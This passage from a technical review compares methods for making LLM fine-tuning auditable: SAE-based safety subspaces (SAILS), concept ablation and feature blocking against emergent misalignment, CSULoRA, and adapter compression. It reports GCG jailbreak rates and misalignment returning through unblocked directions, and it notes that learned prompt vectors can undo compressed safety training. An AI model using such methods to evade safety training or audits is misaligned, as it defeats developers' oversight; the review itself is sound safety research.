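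In a second comparison, the average angle between the main subspaces of the old and new dictionaries was about 74 degrees. It would be about 77 degrees for two random subspaces of that size, so the dictionaries were slightly better aligned than chance.

The adapters are a further problem. Prasanth K reports that they gave the same outputs as the original model on his test prompts, so the changes he measured may have little to do with useful behaviour. He used one seed and one training dataset. The study is by a single independent researcher, which isn't a reason to reject it, but nobody has replicated it and it contains at least one unresolved inconsistency. The share of weakly matched features is about 65% in a figure but above 99% in a table.

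A better test for FSRL would keep the old decoder fixed and train a new encoder to reproduce the adapter's changes. This would show whether the decoder's existing directions are sufficient, separately from whether the old encoder recognises an unfamiliar input. FSRL already trains a new encoder for a fixed decoder, and its 92% recovery on preference loss suggests that the directions were nearly sufficient for that objective.

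Wedgwood and colleagues ran DSPA with public SAEs and with versions they had trained further on conversations, to test how the dictionary affects behaviour. On Gemma-2-2B, the two did equally well on average. On Gemma-2-9B, lowering features gave an MT-Bench score of 3.48 with the tuned SAE and 3.04 with the public one, though these scores came from a different judge than the main results. A developer could therefore improve a dictionary before using it to fine-tune a model. But further training can change what a feature represents, so an auditor would have to recheck the labels.

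## Can training be confined to chosen directions at no cost?

FSRL kept every change inside a labelled dictionary, and its models often wrote incoherent text. SAILS, a safety-training method from Wang and colleagues, starts a LoRA adapter in directions built from SAE features but lets it move away from them during training. SAILS made models safer than ordinary LoRA did, with no visible loss of general ability on the one model where the test was informative, but much of what the adapters learned lay outside the chosen directions. Other researchers have instead picked directions for training to avoid.

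### How SAILS builds its subspace

SAILS stands for Safety Alignment via Interpretable Low-rank Subspace. It prepares the adapter in three steps at each chosen layer:

1. Run the model on safe and unsafe responses, and record each SAE feature's average activation on both. Keep the features with the largest absolute differences.
2. Collect those features' decoder directions. Find the main axes along which they vary, enough to cover 80% of the variation, and make the axes perpendicular.
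3. Set the 16 columns of B to the first 16 axes, multiplied by 0.1, and start training.

An optional penalty discourages the model from leaving the subspace:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ‖P_orth h‖²

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, P_orth h is the part of it outside the subspace, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. P_orth h is an odd thing to penalise, because h has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B and encodes grammar, topic and everything else the model represents, nearly all of it outside the subspace's 16 directions. Driving the penalty to zero would erase that information, so λ has to be small. Penalising only the part of the adapter's own output that lies outside the subspace would be more direct.

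The name "safety subspace" may also overstate how specific the subspace is to safety. The published settings list a "top feature percentage" of 30%. If that means 30% of the dictionary, SAILS keeps about 4,900 features, more than twice the number of dimensions. The first 16 axes would then mostly reflect the directions of thousands of features, whether or not those features have much to do with refusing harmful requests. The method also weights all the selected features equally and ignores whether each is more active in safe or unsafe responses.

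### Results on three models

Wang and colleagues trained base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse, on 2,883 ordinary instructions and 11,532 conversations in which a model had resisted attempts to elicit harm. A judge model scored replies to new harmful prompts from 1 to 5, counting 1 or 2 as safe. General ability is a score from 0 to 1 on multiple-choice and yes/no tests. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of each weight update separately.

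| Method | Safe replies, Gemma-2-2B | Safe replies, Gemma-2-9B | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Ability, Gemma-2-2B | Ability, Gemma-2-9B | Ability, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 52.8% | 57.6% | 62.0% | 0.431 | 0.411 | 0.674 |
| Safety prompt, no training | 88.0% | 94.2% | 90.6% | 0.392 | 0.390 | 0.545 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.339 |
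| LoRA | 87.6% | 92.4% | 92.0% | 0.362 | 0.350 | 0.652 |
| DoRA | 89.0% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 0.365 | 0.340 | 0.670 |
| SAILS | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.366 | 0.404 | 0.670 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 94.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 0.495 | 0.570 | 0.685 |

The main result is the 99.6% safety rate on Gemma-2-9B, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests the test used 500 prompts. On a test of that size, two equally safe models would rarely differ by more than about 2.5 points by chance, so the difference between these two trained models is probably real. But the table gives only one value per method, so we can't tell how much the difference would change with another training run.

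Full fine-tuning was a poor baseline. All three fully fine-tuned models scored below chance (about 0.35) on the general ability tests, with Llama-3.1-8B falling from 0.674 to 0.339. Training on about 14,000 examples shouldn't destroy a model's general knowledge, so the training settings were probably bad. On Gemma-2-9B, a safety prompt with no training made the model safer than either full fine-tuning or LoRA did. The advantage might be much smaller against a well-tuned baseline.

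We can learn almost nothing about capability from the two Gemma models, because even the originals scored only slightly above guessing, and the 9B model scored lower than the 2B one. Something probably went wrong in the testing. The Llama results are more useful. SAILS scored 0.670, compared with 0.652 for LoRA and 0.674 for the original model, so if it lost any general ability, the loss was small. Wang and colleagues warn that the original models' scores are not directly comparable with those after fine-tuning, so LoRA and DoRA are the safer comparisons.

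SAILS did better than LoRA on two other safety tests. On HEx-PHI, where 1 is the best possible score, the three SAILS models scored between 1.01 and 1.08, and the LoRA models scored between 1.27 and 1.54. The GCG attack succeeded 13–16% of the time against SAILS and 20–25% of the time against LoRA. The results only partly support the premise that LoRA is less safe than full fine-tuning. LoRA did worse on HEx-PHI with all three models, but the differences in safety rates could be due to chance.

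Some of the safe replies were poor. Asked how to smuggle drugs, one SAILS model began "Who is your favorite superhero?" and then said it didn't understand. Wang and colleagues list changing the subject as one of the model's refusal patterns, but a user would call this reply a malfunction. Multiple-choice tests can't detect this kind of problem, as FSRL's results showed. The preprint doesn't test for over-refusal, though the later conference version does, and the safety rates above don't show whether the model also dodges harmless questions.

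### Does the theorem explain the advantage?

Wang and colleagues argue that superposition makes safety directions hard to find without an SAE, and they offer a proof. Suppose the true safety subspace S has r dimensions. They measure the error of an estimate Ŝ as

E = ‖P_Ŝ − P_S‖

where each P is the matrix that projects vectors onto a subspace, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The method without an SAE takes the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe responses. This gives one vector. Under their assumptions the vector lies inside S, and the squared error works out as 1 + r − 2, so E = √(r − 1). For r = 16 that is 3.87, however much data one collects.

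The error comes entirely from returning one vector when the answer needs sixteen. Superposition plays no part in the calculation, so one vector from a perfect SAE or from a model without superposition would have the same error. The result also has little to do with LoRA, which never computes this average. A rank-16 adapter learns sixteen directions at once from gradients on thousands of examples. A fairer method to compare with LoRA would collect many separate differences between safe and unsafe activations and keep the sixteen main axes.

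With an SAE, the theorem bounds the error by

E ≤ 2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν)

where ν is the largest distance between a decoder direction and the true direction it stands for, and σ₀ measures how distinct the true directions are. Take the easiest case, in which the true directions are perpendicular unit vectors, so σ₀ = 1. With r = 16 the bound is 8ν/(1 − 4ν), and it drops below 3.87 only if ν is less than about 0.165. Every decoder direction would have to be within about 9.5 degrees of the true one. Nobody can check this in a real model, because nobody knows the true directions.

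The proof also assumes that features unrelated to safety are equally active, on average, in safe and unsafe responses. But refusals tend to be shorter and more apologetic than compliant answers, so features for length and tone could also be selected. The theorem covers only a subspace built from exactly the right r features, while SAILS can select many more and compress them.

Wang and colleagues see SAILS's results at different ranks as support for the theorem. On Gemma-2-2B, the safety rate rose from 86.2% at rank 1 to 96.8% at rank 16, then fell to 92.4% at rank 32. Adding directions helped up to a point, but many theories would predict that. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 was enough for the reasoning models they studied.

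### Starting point or constraint?

To separate the two parts of SAILS, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B with each part alone, both together and neither. The table gives the safety rates:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA start | 87.6% | 90.4% |
| Start in the safety subspace | 96.8% | 95.2% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the starting point. Adding the penalty raised the safety rate by 2.8 points in one case and lowered it by 1.6 in the other, and both differences could be due to chance. So the penalty does not clearly reduce safety. The comparison does not cover general ability, which a penalty on the whole activation vector seems more likely to damage.

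The *safety* directions may not have produced the gain. Ordinary LoRA starts B at zero. The gradient for A is multiplied by B, so A doesn't change on the first step and changes slowly for a while after. SAILS starts B away from zero, so A changes from the first step, as it would with any other non-zero B. Training with 16 random perpendicular columns at the same scale would separate the two explanations, but the preprint reports no such run.

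Wang and colleagues varied the layers, the rank and the size of the SAE, and the version in their main results was the safest in every comparison. If they chose that version by its test scores, its lead over LoRA is somewhat inflated. But at rank 16, even the lowest-scoring setting, which used all 26 layers, reached 92.4%, well above LoRA.

### What can an auditor still read after training?

SAILS fixes only where B starts. Wang and colleagues concede that the subspace shifts during training, and they measured the angle between the initial and final subspaces. An angle of 0 degrees means no change, and 90 degrees means the two have nothing in common. The last column is a rough conversion that treats all 16 directions as having turned by the average angle.

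| Model | Average angle | Share of the final directions outside the original subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41° | 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54° | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44° | 49% |

The adapter with the 99.6% safety rate drifted furthest. By this estimate, about two thirds of what it can write lies outside the subspace that SAILS built, so an auditor who described it by the original features would miss most of it.

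With the penalty, the reported angles fall to between 10 and 13 degrees, which would put only 3–5% outside the chosen subspace. These figures need checking because, for all three models, both the angle and a second measure of distance are exactly a quarter of their values without the penalty, to the last printed digit. Six separate measurements would hardly ever all shrink by the same factor, so some of the numbers may be calculated estimates. A simpler way to prevent drift is to freeze B and train only A, so that the adapter can never write outside the chosen subspace. It would be worth measuring how much this reduces the model's capability.

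It is also somewhat unclear how much of the adapter SAILS controls. The settings list adapters on one attention matrix in five layers of Gemma-2-9B. At rank 16, those would have about 614,000 parameters, less than 0.01% of the model, but Wang and colleagues report training 0.19%. Prasanth K's rank-16 adapters covered all four attention matrices in every layer of the same model and made up exactly that share. If SAILS also trained all of those, most of its adapter started from ordinary random values rather than from the safety subspace.

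The evidence about the features themselves is mixed. The five published examples have labels such as "Data privacy and user consent" and "Legal considerations and regulations", which describe topics rather than refusal, and none comes from a layer that SAILS used to build its subspace. A steering test is more convincing. Wang and colleagues multiplied the activations of the top 50 features at layer 15 of the original Gemma-2-2B by 2.5, which lowered the toxicity of the model's replies from 0.42 to 0.28. Weakening the same features raised toxicity. This shows that the features affect behaviour in the original model, but not that the trained adapter works through them.

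Even a subspace that did not change might need new labels, because fine-tuning can change how the rest of the model uses it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applied SAEs trained on the original Gemma 3 1B to four fine-tuned versions. Training on a reasoning task barely changed the raw activations, whose cosine similarity to the originals was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22. But the SAE's feature activations became steadily less similar to the original ones as training went on.

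### Keeping training away from unwanted directions

Confining an adapter to 16 directions excludes nearly all directions, including some the task may need. Researchers can instead block a few directions and allow the rest. This should reduce capability less, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

#### Concept ablation

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, start from the fact that several different rules can fit the same training data. They find SAE features that stand for an unwanted concept and ablate them while the model trains. For a feature with unit direction d, one way to do this is to replace each activation vector h with

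h − (h · d)d

The concept is then missing from the activations, so training can't lower the loss by relying on it and has to find another rule.

They tested this on two tasks. In one, gender was a misleading clue to the right answer. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to answer only the intended one. According to *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, another workshop version of the work, the models learned the intended rule in 13 of 17 cases, far more often than when the researchers ablated random features.

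The full method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), also works against emergent misalignment. According to the summary by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, CAFT reduced misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion weights. They say it offers a better trade-off between reducing misalignment and preserving task performance than their own remedy, stopping training early. Its main drawback is the labour involved, since each model needs its own SAEs and a person to interpret the features.

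Early stopping needs neither, so it is the baseline that other methods should improve on. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA, and only two became misaligned with both random seeds. In the runs that became misaligned, the last aligned checkpoint had already learned 93% of the task on average. When models were trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the learning, and no checkpoint was both aligned and at least 90% trained. Blocking concepts would be most valuable in cases like this, where a model becomes misaligned as it learns the task, but the task may also need the concepts that an auditor wants to block.

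#### Penalising a feature only when it grows

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested that conflict in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad advice in one field, such as finance, and tried to stop the model from becoming harmful elsewhere.

They first compared the original model with a misaligned one to find SAE features at layer 20 whose activity had changed. They kept 20 features that passed a causal test in both directions: pushing the original model along the feature made it misaligned, and pushing the misaligned model the other way repaired it. During training, they then penalised any of these features that moved in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty on each token is

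max(0, new activation − original activation)²

If the original activation is 2, the penalty is 9 when training raises it to 5 and zero when training lowers it to 1.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times stronger cut it to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of this incoherence, and misalignment still fell from 38% to 3%.

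The same 20 features, found with financial advice, worked across six fields. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. The tests of the intended task had only 30 to 100 prompts per field, so the true loss could be zero or several times larger than measured.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also ran the control that SAILS lacks, penalising either random features or those that had changed most. This reduced misalignment only partly or not at all, so the choice of directions mattered. But they chose the features by their effect on the model's behaviour, so the method would work just as well if none of the features had a label.

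Even with the features blocked under strong penalties, misalignment gradually came back when training continued for more epochs. Restoring the original activations at layer 20 removed it again, so the harmful signal still passed through that layer, in directions outside the 20 blocked features. A second search found new features that could steer misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower. An auditor can't treat a list of blocked features as proof that a model hasn't learned the behaviour, and a developer who uses this method still has to stop training before misalignment returns.

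*Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* proposes a related constraint for ordinary tasks. It estimates the directions that control refusal and keeps all fine-tuning perpendicular to them so that the training leaves refusal unchanged. SAILS also looks for safety directions, but it trains inside them to teach refusal.

### A correction with no readable directions

CSULoRA, from Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, repairs an adapter after training and takes its directions from weights instead of features. For each adapted matrix, it subtracts the base model's weights from those of the developer's safety-trained version:

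V = W_aligned − W_base

The largest components of V define one subspace of inputs and one of outputs. CSULoRA splits the adapter's update BA into four blocks, depending on whether the input side and the output side lie in these subspaces. It keeps the block that is inside on both sides and multiplies each of the others by

1 / (1 + E_b/E_ref)

Here E_b is the block's energy (the sum of its squared entries), and E_ref is the energy of the fully inside block plus 5% of the total energy.

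Suppose the fully inside block has 40% of the energy and the other three have 20% each. Then E_ref is 45%, and CSULoRA multiplies the other three blocks by 0.69. If instead the inside block has 2%, the fully outside block has 90%, and the mixed blocks have 4% each, E_ref is 7%, and CSULoRA multiplies the outside block by 0.07 and the mixed blocks by 0.64. CSULoRA shrinks blocks most when the update lies mostly outside the aligned directions, but it never removes a block completely. It then compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

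Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested this on their adapters trained on data that included a small share of unsafe examples. SafeLoRA, an earlier method, uses the same kind of weight difference but removes everything outside the subspace in the layers it corrects. RESTA adds a safety vector to the weights.

| | Llama-3.2-3B: IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B: AdvBench compliance | Gemma-3-4B: IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: AdvBench compliance |
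|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| RESTA | 66.5% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA made both models about as safe as they had been before fine-tuning. On Gemma it kept all of LoRA's improvement on IFEval, and on Llama it kept 60%. The 3.8-point loss on Llama is small enough to be due to chance, but it is also the best estimate of the correction's effect there. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a science test, stayed within about a point of LoRA's.

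The results don't establish that a soft correction is better than a hard one. SafeLoRA corrects only the layers that cross a threshold, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used its default threshold without tuning. SafeLoRA may have failed on Llama because it left most layers uncorrected. The study also used only one training seed per model and computed the AdvBench scores by searching for phrases.

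An auditor learns little from the correction. V contains everything the developer's later training changed, including how the model follows instructions and formats a chat, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call it only a proxy for safety. That mixture may be why the gains on IFEval survived. CSULoRA can measure how much of each matrix's update lies outside the aligned directions, which could help an auditor decide where to look first, but those directions are unlabeled.

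## Is it cheaper to interpret an adapter after training?

CSULoRA lets an adapter train freely and corrects it afterwards. A developer can likewise train an ordinary adapter first and interpret it later. Interpreting the adapter doesn't change the model, so the model loses no capability as long as the original adapter stays in use. Ward and colleagues took this approach by training SAEs on a rank-1 adapter's activations, and Prasanth K did so by training them on the changes adapters make.

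A description can also be in plain language. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains a second LoRA adapter that a developer can attach to a fine-tuned model and later detach. While it is attached, the model answers questions about its own weight changes, such as "What topic have you been trained on?" But the answers don't identify any latent that an auditor could delete to check them.

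An auditor has to change the model to get that kind of evidence, either by reorganising what fine-tuning added or by making the model run on its interpretable parts alone. Both changes can reduce the model's capability.

### Rewriting an adapter in a new basis

Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, rewrite an ordinary adapter partway through training. Their method, Learned-Basis LoRA, first trains the adapter without any constraint. It then finds a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of B, and makes them the columns of a new matrix, U. With C = UᵀB, the update becomes

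BAx = UCAx

After the switch, U stays frozen while C and A keep training, so the adapter can write only in directions it had already learned.

The switch didn't change accuracy in any of 14 tests, and the rebuilt B differed from the original by at most 0.25%. The algebra guarantees that the adapter's output stays the same, because moving C from one side of the product to the other is one of the changes of M that never affect it. For the same reason, the new basis doesn't give the latents a fixed meaning. Rotating U's columns produces another perpendicular basis for the same subspace, and the method gives no reason to prefer either one. Sato and colleagues got mixed results with rotated bases, and they don't claim that any single column is special or say what the columns mean.

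The constraint could still reduce capability during the rest of training. The table compares Learned-Basis LoRA with an unconstrained LoRA adapter ("Full" in the paper) on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over two seeds.

| Test | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, learned basis | Llama, LoRA | Llama, learned basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.3 | 56.6 | 61.9 | 63.7 |
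| MathQA | 50.0 | 49.8 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 37.2 | 34.5 | 26.6 | 26.8 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 68.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.1 | 77.9 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.3 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 72.3 |

The constrained adapter did slightly better on every test with Llama and worse on four of six with Qwen. Each test had about 256 questions, so chance could explain any of these differences, including the 4.7-point loss on GSM8K. The constrained adapter had 29% fewer trainable weights on Qwen and 40% fewer on Llama.

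The constraint seems to reduce capability only slightly partly because it is applied late. In a separate experiment with Qwen, the GSM8K score fell from 37.1% to 31.5% by the end of training when the basis was frozen after 100 of 400 steps, but rose from 51.6% to 53.1% when it was frozen after 300.

#### How few directions carry the behaviour?

Sato and colleagues adapted three matrices in each of four late layers. When they kept only the two strongest directions in each matrix and continued training, Qwen scored 55.5% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% when they kept eight and 57.0% when they kept the whole basis. So 24 directions in total performed nearly as well as the whole basis. But because training continued after the cut, the remaining directions may have taken over the functions of the deleted ones. An ordinary rank-2 adapter might have scored just as well, but the paper doesn't include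 one.

In another test, Sato and colleagues took a finished unconstrained adapter and, without retraining, kept only the part in the learned subspace. On Qwen, this part had 95.9% of the energy in the adapter's write matrices, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.3% to 53.1%. Since the original model scored 32.4%, deleting 4% of the energy removed 28% of the improvement. On Llama, a similar deletion removed only 7%, so a component's energy is a poor guide to how much it affects accuracy.

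Ranking directions by the effect of deleting them worked better. Qwen scored 55.3% on GSM8K with the 32 most influential directions across all the adapted matrices, but 32.0% with random sets of 32, no better than the original model. Deleting the most influential direction in each adapter lowered Qwen's score by 14.3 points but Llama's by only 0.8 points, or two questions, so not every adapter has one direction that an auditor should examine first.

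Sato and colleagues also report that the strongest directions cluster in late layers, in the query, attention-output and MLP down-projection matrices. But they put adapters only there, so the strongest directions couldn't have been anywhere else.

### Compressing a behaviour into part of a model

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, start from full fine-tuning instead of an adapter. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the change, ΔW, and look for a small part of it that preserves the new behaviour:

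W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

Here M is a mask of ones and zeros (not the invertible matrix of earlier sections), and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each row and each column of the weight matrix has a gate, and a weight keeps its change only if its row gate and column gate are both open. In a four-by-four matrix with two row gates and one column gate open, two of the 16 weights keep their changes.

Training closes as many gates as it can while keeping the loss on the fine-tuning task below a limit. This limit varied by task and model, from 1% to 50% above the loss reached after a warm-up period. Training also adjusts the remaining changes so they can compensate for the ones it removes.

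The table shows results for safety training on 5,000 examples, half of them harmful requests. The refusal rates come from about 200 new harmful prompts.

| Model | Part of the mask closed | Refusals: base / full fine-tuning / compressed | MMLU: base / full fine-tuning / compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 32.0 / 94.0 / 88.5 | 40.3 / 46.0 / 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81% | 47.5 / 100 / 96.5 | 54.1 / 55.3 / 54.8 |
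| Mistral-7B | 59% | 25.5 / 100 / 97.5 | 59.8 / 50.1 / 57.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 84% | 76.5 / 99.0 / 98.0 | 48.5 / 47.1 / 48.6 |

The compressed models recovered 91% to 97% of full fine-tuning's gain in refusals. Mistral also regained most of the general knowledge score it had lost in full fine-tuning, presumably because closing a gate returns part of the model to its original state. The experiment didn't measure over-refusal, so some of the refusals could reflect a general tendency not to answer.

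Refusing harmful requests seems easy to compress. But when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to write in the style of Shakespeare, compression closed only 30% to 55% of the mask, and the compressed models recovered only 28% to 66% of the gain in a judge model's style score. Instruction following, like style, affects almost every answer, so it may be similarly hard to compress, but Lin and colleagues didn't test it.

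#### Was the small subnetwork there all along?

Lin and colleagues also tried masking the finished DeepSeek model without adjusting its weights. The mask closed only 28% or 34%, depending on the training objective, compared with 81% when the weights could change too. Refusal rates were similar, at 99.0% and 98.0% with fixed weights and 96.5% with adjustable ones. The extra training therefore seems to have created the compact subnetwork. An auditor who studied it would learn how a model *can* refuse harmful requests, but not necessarily how the original fine-tuned model did so.

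Lin and colleagues describe the subnetwork as necessary for the behaviour "by construction". This is true, but it is a weak guarantee because the subnetwork contains every change that fine-tuning made. Deleting it restores the base model, as deleting the whole of any adapter would. The open gates are also unlabelled, and they control individual entries of the model's activations, which are usually polysemantic.

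"Reversible" refers to a second step, in which Lin and colleagues train 20 vectors that go before the prompt. The vectors bring the behaviour back towards the base model's without changing any weights. They reduced the compressed Vicuna model's refusal rate from 98.0% to 74.5%, slightly below the base model's 76.5%, and DeepSeek's from 96.5% to 56.5%.

The same vectors could be used to attack safety training. In all six combinations of model and task that Lin and colleagues compared, the vectors moved the compressed model closer to its base model than similar vectors moved the ordinary fine-tuned model. An attacker would need access to the weights, which would also allow worse attacks. But compressing a safety behaviour to help an auditor may also make that behaviour easier to switch off. Lin and colleagues suggest not releasing compressed models as one precaution.

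### What does it cost to run a model through an SAE?

An auditor can read SAE features while the model runs normally, but the features may leave out something important. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions removes this doubt, because later layers then receive only what the features encode. However, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to capture, and this loss was serious for GPT-4 in Gao and colleagues' test.

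Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, reduce this cost by adapting the model to the SAE. They insert a frozen SAE and train LoRA adapters so that the model's predictions match those it made without the SAE. The measure is the gap in next-token loss:

gap = loss with the SAE − loss without it

If inserting an SAE raised the loss from 2.50 to 2.60, for example, closing 40% of that gap would bring it down to 2.56. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the gap across SAEs of different sizes and sparsities, and across Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion weights.

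Circuit analysis often needs SAEs at several layers, and their errors accumulate. With SAEs at seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83 nats, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 2,500. That makes the model useless. LoRA reduced the loss to 2.78 nats, a probability of about 1 in 16. With three SAEs, LoRA reduced the loss from 3.55 nats (about 1 in 35) to 2.45 nats (about 1 in 12).

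The table shows how much of this improvement carried over to benchmarks when there was one SAE. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending for a passage.

| Model and test | No SAE | SAE | SAE and LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
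| Gemma-2-27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

LoRA regained about a quarter to half of the lost points, leaving a loss of up to 4.3 points. There were no tests of instruction following or refusal, and none of the models had just been fine-tuned for a new task. Interpreting a new adapter this way would probably reduce capability more, because an SAE trained on the original model may miss what the adapter changed.

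Adaptation didn't make the features easier to understand. Their automated interpretability score was 0.832 before and 0.830 after. The repair also adds an ordinary dense adapter, whose latents have no fixed meaning. An auditor would understand what passes through the SAE but not the new weights that process it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, and that they haven't shown their method helps find more faithful circuits.

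The model may not need to change. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, briefly trained the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap, and on Gemma-2-2B it did slightly better than adapting the model with LoRA. Combining different repairs added little, which suggests that they all correct the same error. Some SAEs became better at matching single features to known concepts but worse at separating a misleading clue from the concept of interest. Training the SAE is still the more attractive repair for an audit, because auditors can then examine the same model that the developer will use.

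### Retraining a finished model for sparse attention

In an attention layer, each token gathers information from earlier tokens. Several units called heads do this in parallel, and each connection between two tokens in a head is called an edge. Ordinary attention gives every edge a nonzero weight, so tracing where a piece of information came from can involve a huge number of paths.

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trains a finished model to use as few attention edges as possible. Each edge has a gate that is either open or closed, and the model uses the two tokens involved to compute the probability that the gate opens. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the target and eases when it is over.

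| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

At 0.44%, a typical head in OLMo-7B reads from only one or two positions for each token. The paper's summary says that the models retain their original loss, but the loss targets were slightly higher than the original. OLMo-7B's loss rose by 0.047 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 5%. The sparse model's scores stayed close to the original's on a range of benchmarks.

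The sparse models were easier to trace. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, explaining 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer edges. The one exception was the task of choosing a year later than a given one, where the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original when Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their average importance over many examples. They suspect that the sparse model uses different circuits for different examples of the same task.

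This conversion takes a lot of compute, about 14 days on eight high-end GPUs for OLMo-7B. The LoRA adapter that made the model's attention sparse had a rank of 400, so an auditor couldn't easily read the adapter itself. Draye and colleagues trained and tested the models on short texts (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B), and performance might drop more on tasks that combine information from many distant places in a text. They didn't test safety training or apply the method to a model with a backdoor. An auditor who applied it to such a model would first have to check that the backdoor had survived 400,000 steps of further training, and that the smaller circuit worked in the same way as the original one.

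### Constrain the adapter, or analyse it later?

The main objection to analysing an adapter after training is that the analysis may describe the adapter without isolating what causes its behaviour. Masiak and colleagues point out that researchers train SAEs to reconstruct activations, not to find what causes a model's output. They cite a benchmark in which SAE features were about as good as raw neurons at locating the variables that a model's answer depends on. TopKLoRA's latents, by contrast, make up the entire fine-tuning update.

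That argument is weaker than it seems, because an ordinary adapter's latents also make up its whole update. TopKLoRA's real advantage is that it gives an auditor a definite set of latents to delete.

Analyzing an adapter after training has practical advantages. A developer has to choose a constraint before training and accept its drawbacks in every model, including those that never need an audit, whereas analysis can wait until there is a reason for suspicion. Analysis is also the only option for an auditor who receives a finished adapter. Kim and colleagues showed that it can work well when they removed known backdoors from ordinary LoRA models.

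Masiak and colleagues made the closest direct comparison. They searched for circuits in sparse and dense adapters with the same rank and training data, and found that the circuits in the sparse adapters were smaller. But they didn't first rewrite the dense adapters in a better basis or train an SAE on their activations, so the comparison left out the best tools for interpreting an adapter after training.

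Other comparisons on the same model and data cover only part of the question. Sato and colleagues compare a late constraint with no constraint, but only on accuracy, and they don't try to remove an unwanted behaviour. Lin and colleagues compare masking a finished model with retraining it to be compact, but only on one model and one task. Karvonen compares two ways to repair SAE insertion, both applied after training.

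None of these papers runs a fair test, which would train an ordinary adapter and a constrained one on the same poisoned data and analyze the ordinary one with the best available methods. The test would then remove the backdoor from both adapters and compare their scores for refusal, over-refusal and instruction following before and after the removal.
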